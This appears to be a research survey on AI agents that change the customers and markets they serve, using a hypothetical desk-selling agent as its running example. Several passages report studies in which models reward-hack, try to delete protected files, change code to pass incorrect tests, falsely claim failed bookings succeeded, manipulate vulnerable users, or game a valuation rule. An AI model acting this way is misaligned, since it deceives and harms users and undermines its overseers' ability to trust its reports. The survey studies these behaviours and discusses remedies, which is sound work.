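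In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used this definition to measure how much search engines control where people go online. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service in search results. The researchers had no access to Google's systems, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results on the user's screen. For each search, it randomly chose to leave the page unchanged, swap two results, or hide ads and shopping boxes. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too fast for users to notice.

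Over five months, 85 volunteers made about 45,600 usable clicks, nearly all of them on Google. The top result got 43% of clicks in its normal place, 24% when the extension moved it down one place and about 16% when it moved it down two. Google's performative power over these clicks was therefore at least 0.27. In every arrangement, the result shown first got the most clicks. If a search engine ranked pages by their clicks, those clicks could therefore seem to confirm its ranking even if another page deserved the top place. However, Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than other results did when they were moved there.

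Like the reserve experiment at Bing, the study couldn't show how websites would respond if the search engine made the change for everyone.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a similar extension to study the AI-written summaries that Google shows above some results. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States and hid the summaries from a randomly chosen group for two weeks. On searches that would normally have a summary, hiding it raised clicks on ordinary results from 0.38 to 0.61 per search, so the summaries reduced these clicks by 38%. On searches without a summary, the two groups clicked about equally often. A difference there would have meant that the groups differed in something other than the summaries.

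A third group had to use Google's conversational AI Mode for every search. Many dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get around the change. Those who remained may not have been typical, so Agarwal and Sen treat this group's results as exploratory. The desk agent would have the same problem if it compared only the leads who stayed on its list after three emails.

### The cost of deliberately wrong actions

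All of these tests require the agent to treat some people in a way it expects to be worse. If follow-ups raise the share of buyers from 4% to 8%, the shop loses 22 sales by withholding them from 550 leads. Detecting a smaller effect means losing more sales. If follow-ups raise the share only to 5%, the agent has to withhold them from about 6,700 leads, and the shop loses 67 sales.

The agent can lose fewer sales by making the untreated group smaller. To detect the larger effect, it could withhold follow-ups from about 340 leads and compare them with 3,060 leads that receive follow-ups. It would lose about 14 sales instead of 22, but would need three times as many leads in total.

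In some fields, randomizing would do too much harm at any sample size. Gower-Winter and Krempl discuss models that forecast whether a patient will survive, which doctors may use to choose between treatment aimed at a cure and care aimed only at comfort. Making that choice at random would be unethical. Even search experiments can do too much harm to continue. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recount that a test on Bing in the European Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse. For their own study, they kept the changes small and asked early users for feedback before the main experiment.

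Participants in both browser studies were told that they were taking part in research, and they agreed to it. A shop's leads usually haven't. The desk agent should therefore test by doing less where it can, because people rarely object to not receiving an email. It shouldn't write to people who have unsubscribed, make false claims to see how people react, or exceed the owner's spending limits, however much it might learn.

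### A procedure for the desk agent

In the bad week, replies fell, clicks became more expensive and the rival cut its price. The agent could investigate in this order:

1. **Stop making other changes.** The agent keeps its bids, prices and email schedule as they are and doesn't retrain its models, so that it doesn't cause new shifts while it looks into the old ones.

2. **Use the records first.** It compares the week's replies with its forecasts for those particular leads, checks how many of the clicks its old bid would have won, and phones a few leads in case its emails are going to spam. These checks may explain much of the change at little cost.

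3. **Name the choice.** For each remaining question, the agent writes down the two actions it is choosing between, such as sending a third email or not. If it would do the same thing whatever the test showed, it skips the test.

4. **Choose what to randomize.** Each unit should contain as much of the effect as possible. For emails the unit is a whole office, for bids a whole day, and for discounts a date on which the shop might offer one.

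5. **Calculate the size and cost.** With three tests at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, so the agent uses a threshold of 1.7% for each. To tell a reply rate of 3% from one of 5% with 80% power, it then needs about 2,000 leads in each group, or more if colleagues tend to answer alike. The owner approves the expected cost before the test starts.

6. **Test the emails.** A random half of the offices skip the third email. Both halves then get the same next email on the same day, so a holiday affects them equally. If 5% of the first half reply and 3% of the second, the third email lowered the reply rate by two points. The agent weighs this loss against the replies that the third email itself brought in. If the rates are about the same, it looks for another cause.

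7. **Test the bids.** Over ten days, the agent uses its old bid on five randomly chosen days and its new bid on the other five. It ignores the first few hours after each switch, while rivals' budgets adjust. There are 252 ways to choose the five days. If every day with the new bid is more expensive than every day with the old one, the result is one of the two most extreme possible, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

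8. **Test the discounts.** The agent lists ten possible dates, two weeks apart, and offers a discount on five chosen at random. It then compares the rival's price a week after each date. This takes nearly five months, so the agent has to act before it knows the answer. Until then, it can avoid a price war by keeping its price steady apart from the test discounts.

9. **Keep a holdout.** After choosing a new email policy, the agent leaves a small random group of offices on the old one. If the gap between the groups changes over the following months, it repeats the email test, because the earlier result may no longer hold.

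## When an agent gains by changing the people or market it serves

Once the desk agent knows how its emails and prices affect customers, it can use this to avoid annoying them or to make them easier to sell to. Which of these benefits the agent depends on how its owner or developer scores it.

### Learning and steering

Suppose the agent forecasts whether each customer will choose a black or a white desk, so the workshop can build the desk in advance. The shop's website shows the forecast color first. The agent's current model uses each office's past purchases and is wrong 30% of the time. While this model is in use, 60% of customers choose black.

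A cruder model would predict that every customer will choose a black desk, and it would be wrong about 40% of today's customers. But once every visitor sees black desks first, black starts to seem like the normal choice. After a few months 90% of customers choose it, so the cruder model is wrong about only 10% of them.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a model's performative risk into two parts. If φ is the current model and θ is a new one, then

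PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's loss on current data, and reducing it is called *learning*. The bracketed term is the change in loss from moving the data to D(θ), and reducing it is called *steering*. The cruder model's total loss is 40% + (10% − 40%) = 10%. It predicts today's customers worse and ignores everything the shop knows about them, but it is the performatively optimal choice of the two because it makes customers easier to predict.

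Steering can also help customers. In the first desk example, retraining settled on a price of $417, but the best price was $357. Based on the data collected at $417, cutting the price to $357 would lose $35 a week. But the lower price also improves the shop's reputation, which adds $85 a week. The agent therefore gains $50 a week by steering, and customers pay less. The formula doesn't distinguish this case from the black desks, so someone has to decide separately which changes are acceptable.

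### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learning algorithm will exploit a shift that it causes in its own inputs, called *auto-induced distributional shift*. An incentive is present if some behavior would improve the algorithm's score. It is *hidden* if the algorithm wouldn't learn that behavior more often than chance, however much it trained.

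A news site's recommender could raise its accuracy by driving away readers who are hard to predict. If training credits each recommendation only with the click that follows, the recommender normally doesn't learn to act on this incentive. But a developer who doesn't know why could change the training and accidentally teach it to.

Krueger and colleagues built two simple environments, which they call unit tests, to check for this. In the first, a learner forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so it should forecast zero for both. But if its second forecast is above 0.5, the first number stops varying in the next round. Such a forecast adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the first number easier to forecast in the next.

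The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Training credits each move only with its immediate reward, so the learner is supposed to defect. If it cooperates, it gives up immediate reward for a better situation later and fails the test.

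Ordinary learners nearly always passed both tests. They often failed when the researchers kept the same reward but added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

To see why, suppose one learner always cooperates and another always defects, each in its own copy of the environment. The cooperator gets a reward of 0 per round and the defector gets −0.5, so the selection step copies the cooperator. Neither learner has to work out that cooperating increases later rewards, because selection favors whichever one has improved its own environment. Larger populations and more frequent selection led to more failures.

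Learners sometimes failed even when selection happened after every round and compared only that round's rewards, so a longer time horizon isn't the only cause. The likely reason is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to start from a better position. Q-learning can pick up the same correlation without a population of learners. When started from a point chosen to make this possible, it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs.

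The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment every round. In the example with two learners, the cooperator now arrives where the defector has just been and earns −1, while the defector earns 0.5, so selection copies the defector. Swapping brought cooperation close to its ordinary level in most settings, but with ten learners and selection after every round, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

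Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers returned more often if they liked the top article, and seeing a topic made them more interested in it. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred rounds, a single type of reader usually made up nearly the whole audience. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. The researchers wrote the rules for how readers changed, so the simulation can't measure the effect on real readers, but it isolates the effect of the training method.

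Swapping didn't work in this simulation. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the audience drift apart, so the best recommendation in one is wrong in another. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) repeated the test in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Swapping slowed both learning and drift at first, but it later made the recommenders more accurate, which caused more drift in the end. The desk agent couldn't use swapping anyway, because it has only one market.

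### Reward hacking through feedback

An agent built on a language model can start to exploit its score without any retraining, by revising its outputs or plan in response to feedback on earlier attempts. As its score rises, so do harmful side effects. Pan and colleagues named this *in-context reward hacking* in 2024. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the results from Pan and colleagues. A GPT-4 agent told to increase engagement with tweets made them more toxic, and a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to finish its task. An agent that advertises desks by email and rewrites its subject line every day to get more opens could drift in the same way from "New desks in stock" to "There is a problem with your order".

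Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet test on four models. Toxicity rose over successive revisions in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5, 69% with Qwen2.5-72B, 76% with GPT-4 and 85% with Llama-3.1-405B. If toxicity had changed at random, it would have risen in about half of the runs. The larger and more capable models in this small group were not safer.

Instructing the model to put safety before the task cut the rate from 69% to 35% for Qwen, but only from 76% to 70% for GPT-4. The paper's method first has the model write a few safety rules for the task. The model then generates several candidates, combines and rewrites them, and picks one that is both safe and effective, or stops if every candidate breaks the rules. This lowered GPT-4's rate to 37%. In a second set of tasks, where agents used simulated tools, the method cut unsafe behavior from 22–33% of cases to 4–7%. GPT-3.5 scored the tweets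 for engagement in place of a real audience.

Newer models still hack rewards. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes text games with built-in loopholes, where models could remember earlier games. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to find a loophole, but once they had used one, they almost always did so again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never cheated in these games. In coding tasks, *COBALT* (2026) reports that even the latest models it tested often changed their programs to satisfy incorrect test cases. If this persistence carries over to sales, the desk agent's owner may have to remove a misleading subject line from the agent's memory as well as forbid it.

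### Training on an audience's reactions

When people score a model, it can raise its score by changing what they believe, rather than by exploiting a flaw in the task as in the loopholes and faulty tests. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches for electronics from real product descriptions. Twenty simulated buyers compared two pitches for each product, and the researchers trained the models on the pitches that most buyers preferred. They also tested a version that learned from the buyers' comments.

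After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on choices and comments, its new pitches beat its old ones 56% of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Qwen3-8B, trained on choices alone, sold no better than before, yet its misrepresentations rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. El and Zou ran similar tests with election messages and social media posts. Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The exception was false information in Llama's social media posts, which became less common.

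Real people also preferred the pitches Llama wrote after training, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that the false claims were the reason.

Feedback can also reward harmless but useless behavior. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "Love" reactions. It began overusing the phrase "bye, sending love!", and the share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. When the researchers gave the reactions less weight in training, the share rose only to 2.0% and the chatbot didn't repeat itself.

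More worryingly, a model may learn which users it can manipulate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on approval from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. It learned to recognize these users from their background and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

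Adding safety examples to the training improved the model's scores on standard safety tests more than it improved this behavior. Using another language model to remove bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. If the desk agent learned to send false deadlines to the most anxious 2% of its leads, an owner who read 50 random emails would have a 36% chance of seeing no false deadlines.

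### Should an agent take its own influence into account?

One response to these results is to build agents that ignore their influence on people. The argument for this begins with the claim that training will find any effective way to raise a score, intended or not. The experiments above support this claim, at least when training is powerful enough.

The argument also assumes that changing people is often an effective way to raise a score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to love them if he did. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one and gains 100 points each time after that, because Bob's new tastes determine the score. A system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore always turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

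The argument also assumes that nobody knows how to write a better score. For example, a system scored by Bob's initial tastes won't try to change them, but if he already believes in conspiracy theories when he starts using it, it will keep showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to score a system that can change people's preferences. Each either rewards some objectionable influence or is so cautious that the system may do nothing in many situations.

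The last premise is that an agent won't seek to change people if it plans as though it couldn't. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes such an agent, which doesn't try to achieve its goals by affecting other agents' decisions or its own later ones.

This premise is the weakest. The learners in Krueger and colleagues' tests had no model of their own influence, yet selection still favored the ones that improved their surroundings. Training can therefore still favor agents that change their surroundings, even when their plans leave out that influence.

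An agent that ignores its influence on people still influences them. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, readers' interests drifted even when the recommendations were random, because readers became more interested in whatever they saw. An agent that can't predict such effects can't keep them within limits. A sales agent that ignored all its influence on people would also be useless, because a sales email works only by influencing its reader.

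One response to these objections is to separate what an agent knows from what its training rewards. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a system that can forecast the effects of its own answers but is never rewarded in training for those effects. A desk agent trained this way could warn its owner that a third email would annoy people, without having learned to benefit from annoying them.

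Such a forecaster may still have to choose between several forecasts, each of which would come true if published. Suppose the shop publishes its sales forecasts. If the agent predicts that desks will sell out this week, buyers hurry and the desks sell out. If it predicts that they won't, buyers wait and some desks go unsold. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) warns that a system scored on accuracy can pick whichever forecast gives it the lower loss. In *Safety from Honesty*, a separate part of the system makes this choice by explicit rules that people can audit.

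*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a way to test whether a model uses its predictions to steer events. The tester asks which experiment people will run next and what the result will be, and adds that they will try to do whatever the model answers. The tester then asks again but says they will ignore the answer. If the model favors simple experiments only in the first case, it may be steering toward a future that is easy to predict.

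### Removing the reward for influence

Farquhar and colleagues change the objective so that influence on people no longer pays. They call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as people's preferences often are. A market price can be delicate too, because deliberately influencing one may be illegal. Their *path-specific objective* scores an action a as if the delicate part Z had developed as it would under some default action ā:

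score(a) = U(a, Z_ā),

where U is the total reward. With the current color model as the default, the desk agent would score the "black for everyone" model on customers whose tastes it hasn't changed. The model would be wrong 40% of the time and lose to the current one, which is wrong 30% of the time. The objective keeps the learning term and drops the steering term.

The agent may still use a change that has already happened. In a small test, an agent could reach an ice cream sooner by pushing a person off a path and into a river. With the new objective, the agent took the long way round, but it took the short path if the person ended up in the river by accident.

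The method assumes that developers can identify the delicate parts and estimate how they would have developed under the default. Experiments alone can't provide this estimate over several steps, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions. The method also assumes that unintended effects are harmless. In the news simulation, three versions of the objective reduced the drift in readers' interests across 100 runs, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because accurate recommendations changed readers' interests even though the agent had no incentive to change them.

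Another approach replaces distant rewards with a person's judgment. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent using only the immediate reward for each step and an overseer's estimate of how much that step improves future prospects. The agent then has no reason to learn a long scheme that the overseer wouldn't recognize as useful. But the overseer has to judge each step well, and the agent can still learn to mislead the overseer within a single step.

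### Penalizing the change itself

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, make influence costly instead of merely unrewarded. They train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then compare these preferences with a "safe" path, such as the one users would follow if the recommendations were random. The distance between the two is

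D = Σ_t E[value of the chosen item under the new preferences − its value under the safe ones].

Suppose a customer would have valued a motorized desk at $400 without the agent's emails, but values it at $450 after receiving them and buys one. The purchase adds $50 to D, which lowers the agent's score.

The method needs a correct model of how preferences lead to choices, records from varied enough recommenders, and a path that is in fact safe. In simulations, a recommender that planned for long-term engagement scored 35% worse on the researchers' measure than one that considered only the next choice. The next-choice recommender scored 40% worse than one with the penalty, so looking only one step ahead reduced unwanted influence but didn't remove it. The penalized recommender's lead is less surprising, because it was trained to stay close to the safe path that the measure uses.

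A penalty also discourages good influence. If the customer values the desk more because an email accurately explained how to use it, D still rises by $50. Krueger and colleagues would rather an agent have no incentive to change people's preferences than have an incentive to preserve them, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

### Limiting how much an agent may do

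*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes *bounded influence*, which caps how far an agent may change a person's preferences, in a single step and in total, compared with a baseline policy. The cap leaves room for some helpful influence, but it requires the same kind of estimate as a penalty. The paper does not test the idea.

Limits on actions are easier to enforce. An owner can allow two emails per lead each month without knowing how an email changes anyone's preferences, and software outside the agent can block the third. This works even if the agent can't detect its own influence. But an owner who sets such a limit is assuming that harm grows with the number of actions, and one email with a false deadline can do more harm than five honest ones.

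The desk agent's owner can combine a limit on emails with the permanent holdout described earlier. The holdout provides the baseline that penalties and caps on influence need. For example, the owner could pause a campaign if the unsubscribe rate in the main group exceeds the holdout's by more than one percentage point. This rule measures behavior, not preferences, so it would miss customers who have come to want a desk they don't need.

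## Whether language-model agents notice their own part in a change

A cap on emails only limits the damage an agent can do. If the agent recognized that its own emails were helping to lower the reply rate, it could stop causing the decline.

Recognizing its own part in a change takes an agent more than one ability. Suppose the reply rate for the desk agent's emails falls from 6% to 3%. The agent *notices* the change if it detects that leads now respond differently. It *adapts* if it finds a policy that works better under the new conditions. It *attributes* the change correctly if it works out how much of the fall its own emails caused and how much would have happened anyway.

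An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. It could notice the fall and wrongly blame a holiday. It could also adapt without noticing anything, for example by always contacting leads by both email and phone, so that it doesn't depend on either one alone. Researchers can test whether the agent noticed by asking it, and whether it adapted by looking at its results. To test attribution, they have to know the true cause and compare it with the agent's explanation, or with a choice the agent makes that would make sense under only one cause.

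### Treating its own choices as evidence

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. Developers turn it into an agent by letting it write actions as well as predict them. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed that such a model can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about the world.

In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on the expert's records learns that an opened box always contains the prize. If the model then has to choose without information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. The prediction is wrong because a choice is evidence of where the prize is only if whoever made it knew.

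The desk agent could make this mistake with discounts. Suppose it learned from the owner's records, which include her discounts but not her conversations with customers. Each month, the market is equally likely to be slow or normal, and the owner could tell which from those conversations. She offered a discount in 90% of weeks in slow months and 10% of weeks in normal ones.

In the first week, the agent has no idea what kind of month it is, so it offers a discount with a probability of 50%. Suppose it does so and sales are good, which happens in 75% of discount weeks in normal months and 25% in slow ones. The chance of a slow month is now 25%. But if the agent treats its own discount like one of the owner's, it calculates

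P(slow | discount, good sales) = (0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 75%.

It therefore offers another discount with a probability of 70%, when it should be 30%. After a second discount and a second good week, the agent is 90% sure that the month is slow, although the sales alone should have made it 90% sure that the month is normal. If customers later start waiting for discounts, the agent will already have a false explanation for the weak sales at full price.

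The remedy is to treat the agent's own action as an *intervention*, written do(a). The agent then updates its belief about the hidden condition θ using only the outcome o that followed the action:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

In the discount example, this removes the 0.9 and the 0.1 from the calculation. The agent can learn from what happened after a discount but not from the fact that it offered one.

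To apply this rule, the model needs information about which parts of its history it wrote and what causes what. Ortega and colleagues point out that if opening a box determined what was inside, the choice would be good evidence about the contents. The problem also disappears if the agent has the information the expert had, so the shop could prevent it by adding notes of the owner's conversations to the records.

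This is a mathematical result about models that imitate records, and it doesn't measure how often current agents make the mistake. Developers usually go on to train a language model on its own outputs. This can reduce the problem, because the training then includes what happens when the model acts without the information the expert had.

### Errors that make further errors more likely

An agent's history can also contain its own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how such mistakes affect what a model does next. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount, even if the total was already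 wrong before that turn.

If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from an error, it has an even chance of completing

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps without one. With p = 0.99, that is about 69 steps. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

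Either the length of the history or the errors in it could have caused this decline. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then compared accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models completed more turns but were no less sensitive to errors in their history.

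Models that reasoned before answering didn't show this sensitivity. Reasoning also let them do much more in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions, while the reasoning model R1 could do more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

In imitation learning, one mistake leads to others by taking the agent into unfamiliar situations. In this experiment, the next sum was no harder than the last, and only the written record had changed. The experiment didn't test whether the models noticed their errors, adapted to them or knew who had made them, but it shows that an agent's own record can worsen its performance even when the task stays the same. If the desk agent writes down a few wrong sales figures, it may write more. Current agents usually reason before they act, which should make this less of a problem than it was for the models that answered directly.

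### Tools that stop working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested how agents respond when a tool they rely on stops working. The agents had to schedule meetings using three groups of interchangeable tools, but only one group worked at a time. In runs of 90 turns, the working group changed up to three times without notice. Partway through, Ye saved each session and continued it in three ways: the working group changed back to an earlier one, changed to one that had never worked before, or stayed the same. All three continuations began from the same history, so any differences between them beyond chance can be attributed to the change.

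The table shows how often each agent completed its task after the first of these branches, over 16 runs.

| Model | No change | Change to a new group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 did best largely because it kept calling several groups at once. After the change to a new group, only a quarter of its calls went to the tools that worked. It completed most of its tasks without settling on the right group, so its success isn't good evidence that it identified the change.

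Ye then told the agents to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded and to switch to another group of tools after a failure. Ye scored accuracy by multiplying the shares of calls that went to the group that worked after each change. With the new instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two models' scores hardly moved. The stronger models could follow the evidence when told to, though they often didn't by default.

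In this test, the agents' calls had no effect on which tools worked, but real tools can fail because of how an agent uses them. In Bottleneck Labs' business test, the agent running on Qwen 3.8 hit the sending limit of its email service, switched to a second service and got blocked there too. Switching would have been correct under Ye's instruction to switch after a failure, but an agent that understood why the first service had stopped would have sent less email.

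*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a grid game in which an agent collects three keys and leaves by a door while seeing only nearby squares. Every 25 steps, the "weather" could change and make moves less reliable. Every 100 steps, the agent's abilities changed, so that its moves failed more often or looking around used more energy. A failed move could therefore come from a change in the environment or in the agent.

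The four strongest models won between 22% and 50% of their games, depending on the model and grid size. But their winning games lasted only 23 to 85 steps on average, so most of these games probably ended before the agent's abilities first changed. The agents also had to reply with an action and no explanation. The results therefore show how well the agents coped with a changing game, but not whether they knew what had changed.

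### Preparing for a downturn

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents over a much longer period, putting them in charge of a simulated lending company's finances for 132 months. Each month, an agent could bring the accounts up to date, try to raise money or do neither. An agent failed if the company's cash fell below zero. The economy followed a fixed path, taken from historical data, that the agents couldn't see in advance.

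Only 16% of runs by 11 models survived to the end, and most failures came around months 40 to 60, during an economic downturn. Two finance professionals who played the same simulation both survived. They built up cash early, to a peak of more than $150 million, which helped them survive the downturn. The small Qwen3.5-9B was the only model to survive most of its runs (four of five), and its cash peaked at about $100 million.

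Some agents failed to notice changes. GPT-5.4 took no action in 99% of months and relied on information from its first month until the cash ran out. Qwen3.5-397B made repeated forecasts but never updated the accounts, so its forecasts started from old figures. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

The downturn was an outside shift, but the agents affected how easily they could raise money. The simulator calculated the chance of raising money by multiplying a market factor by a company factor, which fell after each successful sale of shares and as debt grew. Suppose the market factor falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and an agent's borrowing lowers the company factor from 1 to 0.4. Its chance of getting a loan falls from 80% to 20%. Without the borrowing, the chance would be 50%, so the agent caused 30 points of the fall and the market caused the other 30.

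An agent that blamed only the market for a lender's refusal would wait for better times, and lenders might still turn it down then. Han and colleagues measured survival and the company's final value. Because the simulator tracked both the market and the agent's own actions, researchers could also have asked each agent why a lender had refused and checked the answer.

### Customers and suppliers that respond

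Newer simulations give agents more influence over their markets. In Shi, Li and colleagues' *AutoVend* (2026), an agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. The researchers built the simulator partly from six months of a real vending company's sales records. Customers respond to the agent's prices and stock. If a machine goes from full to a quarter full, each well-stocked product attracts customers half as strongly. A 10% price increase weakens the attraction by about a quarter at a typical site.

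Sales also vary with the weather, holidays and random swings that can carry over from one day to the next. The agent sees what it sold but not how many customers left because a product had run out. When sales fall at a half-empty machine, the agent could conclude that people there have stopped buying snacks. If it then orders less stock, it repeats the airline's error of mistaking the effect of its own restrictions for weak demand.

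Of five models, only GPT-6.1 Sol did better than a simple rule-based program, finishing with an average of 309,000 yuan against the program's 211,000. The other four finished with between 92,000 and 148,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which averaged 103,000, wasted very little stock, but on average a machine it controlled was completely empty one day in four.

In 13 of the 15 runs, the company's assets grew more slowly late in the run than early on. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison can't establish whether the agents learned from feedback, because the season and the agents' stock had also changed. The agents faced the same difficulty in identifying causes. In one case that is easier to interpret, the simulator rejected four of GLM-5.3-Flash's restocking orders on day 163 because too few units were left. The agent corrected the problem at once but didn't change the policy that produced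 it, and it placed the same four orders on day 168.

AutoVend's customers have no memory, so demand recovers as soon as the agent refills a machine or lowers a price. *EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes a business where actions have more lasting effects, a content platform that loses its users if nobody intervenes. The agent can take one action each day. Encouraging engagement keeps users but lowers the quality of the content, while stricter moderation raises quality but discourages creators. Quality also declines by itself, so a bad month can be only partly the agent's fault. The instructions don't describe any of these relationships.

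Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1,595 daily users over a simulated year, while three human experts averaged 1,404. It produced about twice as much content as the next-best model, but the content was of lower quality. An agent could reach this result by trying actions and keeping those that seemed to work, without separating its own effect from the natural decline.

The agents in these runs could see only their latest 128 steps, about four months at one action a day, so they couldn't see earlier actions whose effects persisted. But a longer record didn't reliably help. Gemini 3 Pro did worse with 1,024 steps.

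*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of an agent changing its suppliers. Each tested model ran one of two coffee roasters for 90 simulated days, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other roaster, two farms and two shops. Because the same model always ran the farms, the results show how the farms responded to different buyers.

When Sonnet 5.5 was also the tested model, it offered the farms an average of 15% less than they asked, while the other models offered 2% to 9% less. The farms rejected more of Sonnet's offers but lowered their asking prices more for it than for the other models. Sonnet paid about $4 a kilogram, compared with $5 to $7 for the others. It earned $15,900, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra's $14,400 and nearly three times as much as Claude Opus 5.5. The farms had few alternatives because there were only two roasters to sell to, so the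 same tactic might fail in a larger market.

We can't tell from these results whether Sonnet recognized that its low offers were bringing prices down. Agents received advance notice of outside events, such as a week of bad weather that would cut the harvest, but they had to infer their own effects. An agent that attributed the falling prices to a good harvest could have earned the same income.

In a separate test, agents did plan around their own effect on a price. GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, and each had to reach a profit target within 30 days. At the end, the simulator reduced the value of unsold coffee to its recent market price, based on sales to shops, or to a fixed ceiling if there had been no such sales. Before the end, the two agents stopped selling specialty coffee to shops, which can keep lower prices out of the calculation, and sold it to each other at the highest price the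 rule would accept. But the agents had the simulation's rules in their instructions, and predicting the effect of a planned action from written rules is easier than explaining a past change when the rules are hidden.

The table compares how much influence the agents had in each test.

| Study | Changes from outside | What the agent could change | Did the researchers measure the agent's effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
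| Ye | Which tools worked | Nothing about the tools | No |
| Pezeshkpour and Hruschka | Weather, the agent's abilities | Some hazards on the grid | No |
| Han and colleagues | Economic conditions | Its chance of raising money | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Weather, holidays, random demand | Demand, through prices and stock | Partly, as profit lost through poor prices |
| Hu and colleagues | Natural decline in users and quality | Quality and creators' activity | No |
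| Sugiura and colleagues | Festival, weather, poor harvest | Farms' asking prices | Yes, by comparing buyers |

All six studies mainly test whether agents adapt to a change. They give some indirect evidence about whether agents notice it, since an agent that never adjusts its behavior has probably missed the change. None of them scores whether an agent attributes the change to its own actions.

### The same change with two different causes

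Researchers could test attribution directly by exposing the same agent to the same change twice, once caused by its own actions and once imposed from outside.

The test for the desk agent would use two simulated markets. In the first, people tire of emails, and the agent's third message lowers the reply rate from 5% to 3%. In the second, people don't tire, but the simulator lowers the reply rate to 3% on the same day whatever the agent does. The leads, the prices and all earlier messages are the same in both.

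At this point, the agent has identical records in both runs, so even a perfect agent couldn't tell them apart and should answer that it doesn't know yet. The researchers would then give it time and a budget to find out. If it stops emailing a random half of the leads, that half recovers relative to the other half only in the first market. The researchers could score whether the agent looks for this kind of evidence, how much of the fall it attributes to itself and what it does next.

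Both kinds of run are necessary because an agent might blame itself out of habit. If it blames itself in 80 of 100 runs in which it caused the change and in 75 of 100 in which it didn't, it barely distinguishes the two cases. A further set of runs with no change would show how often the agent explains a change that never happened.

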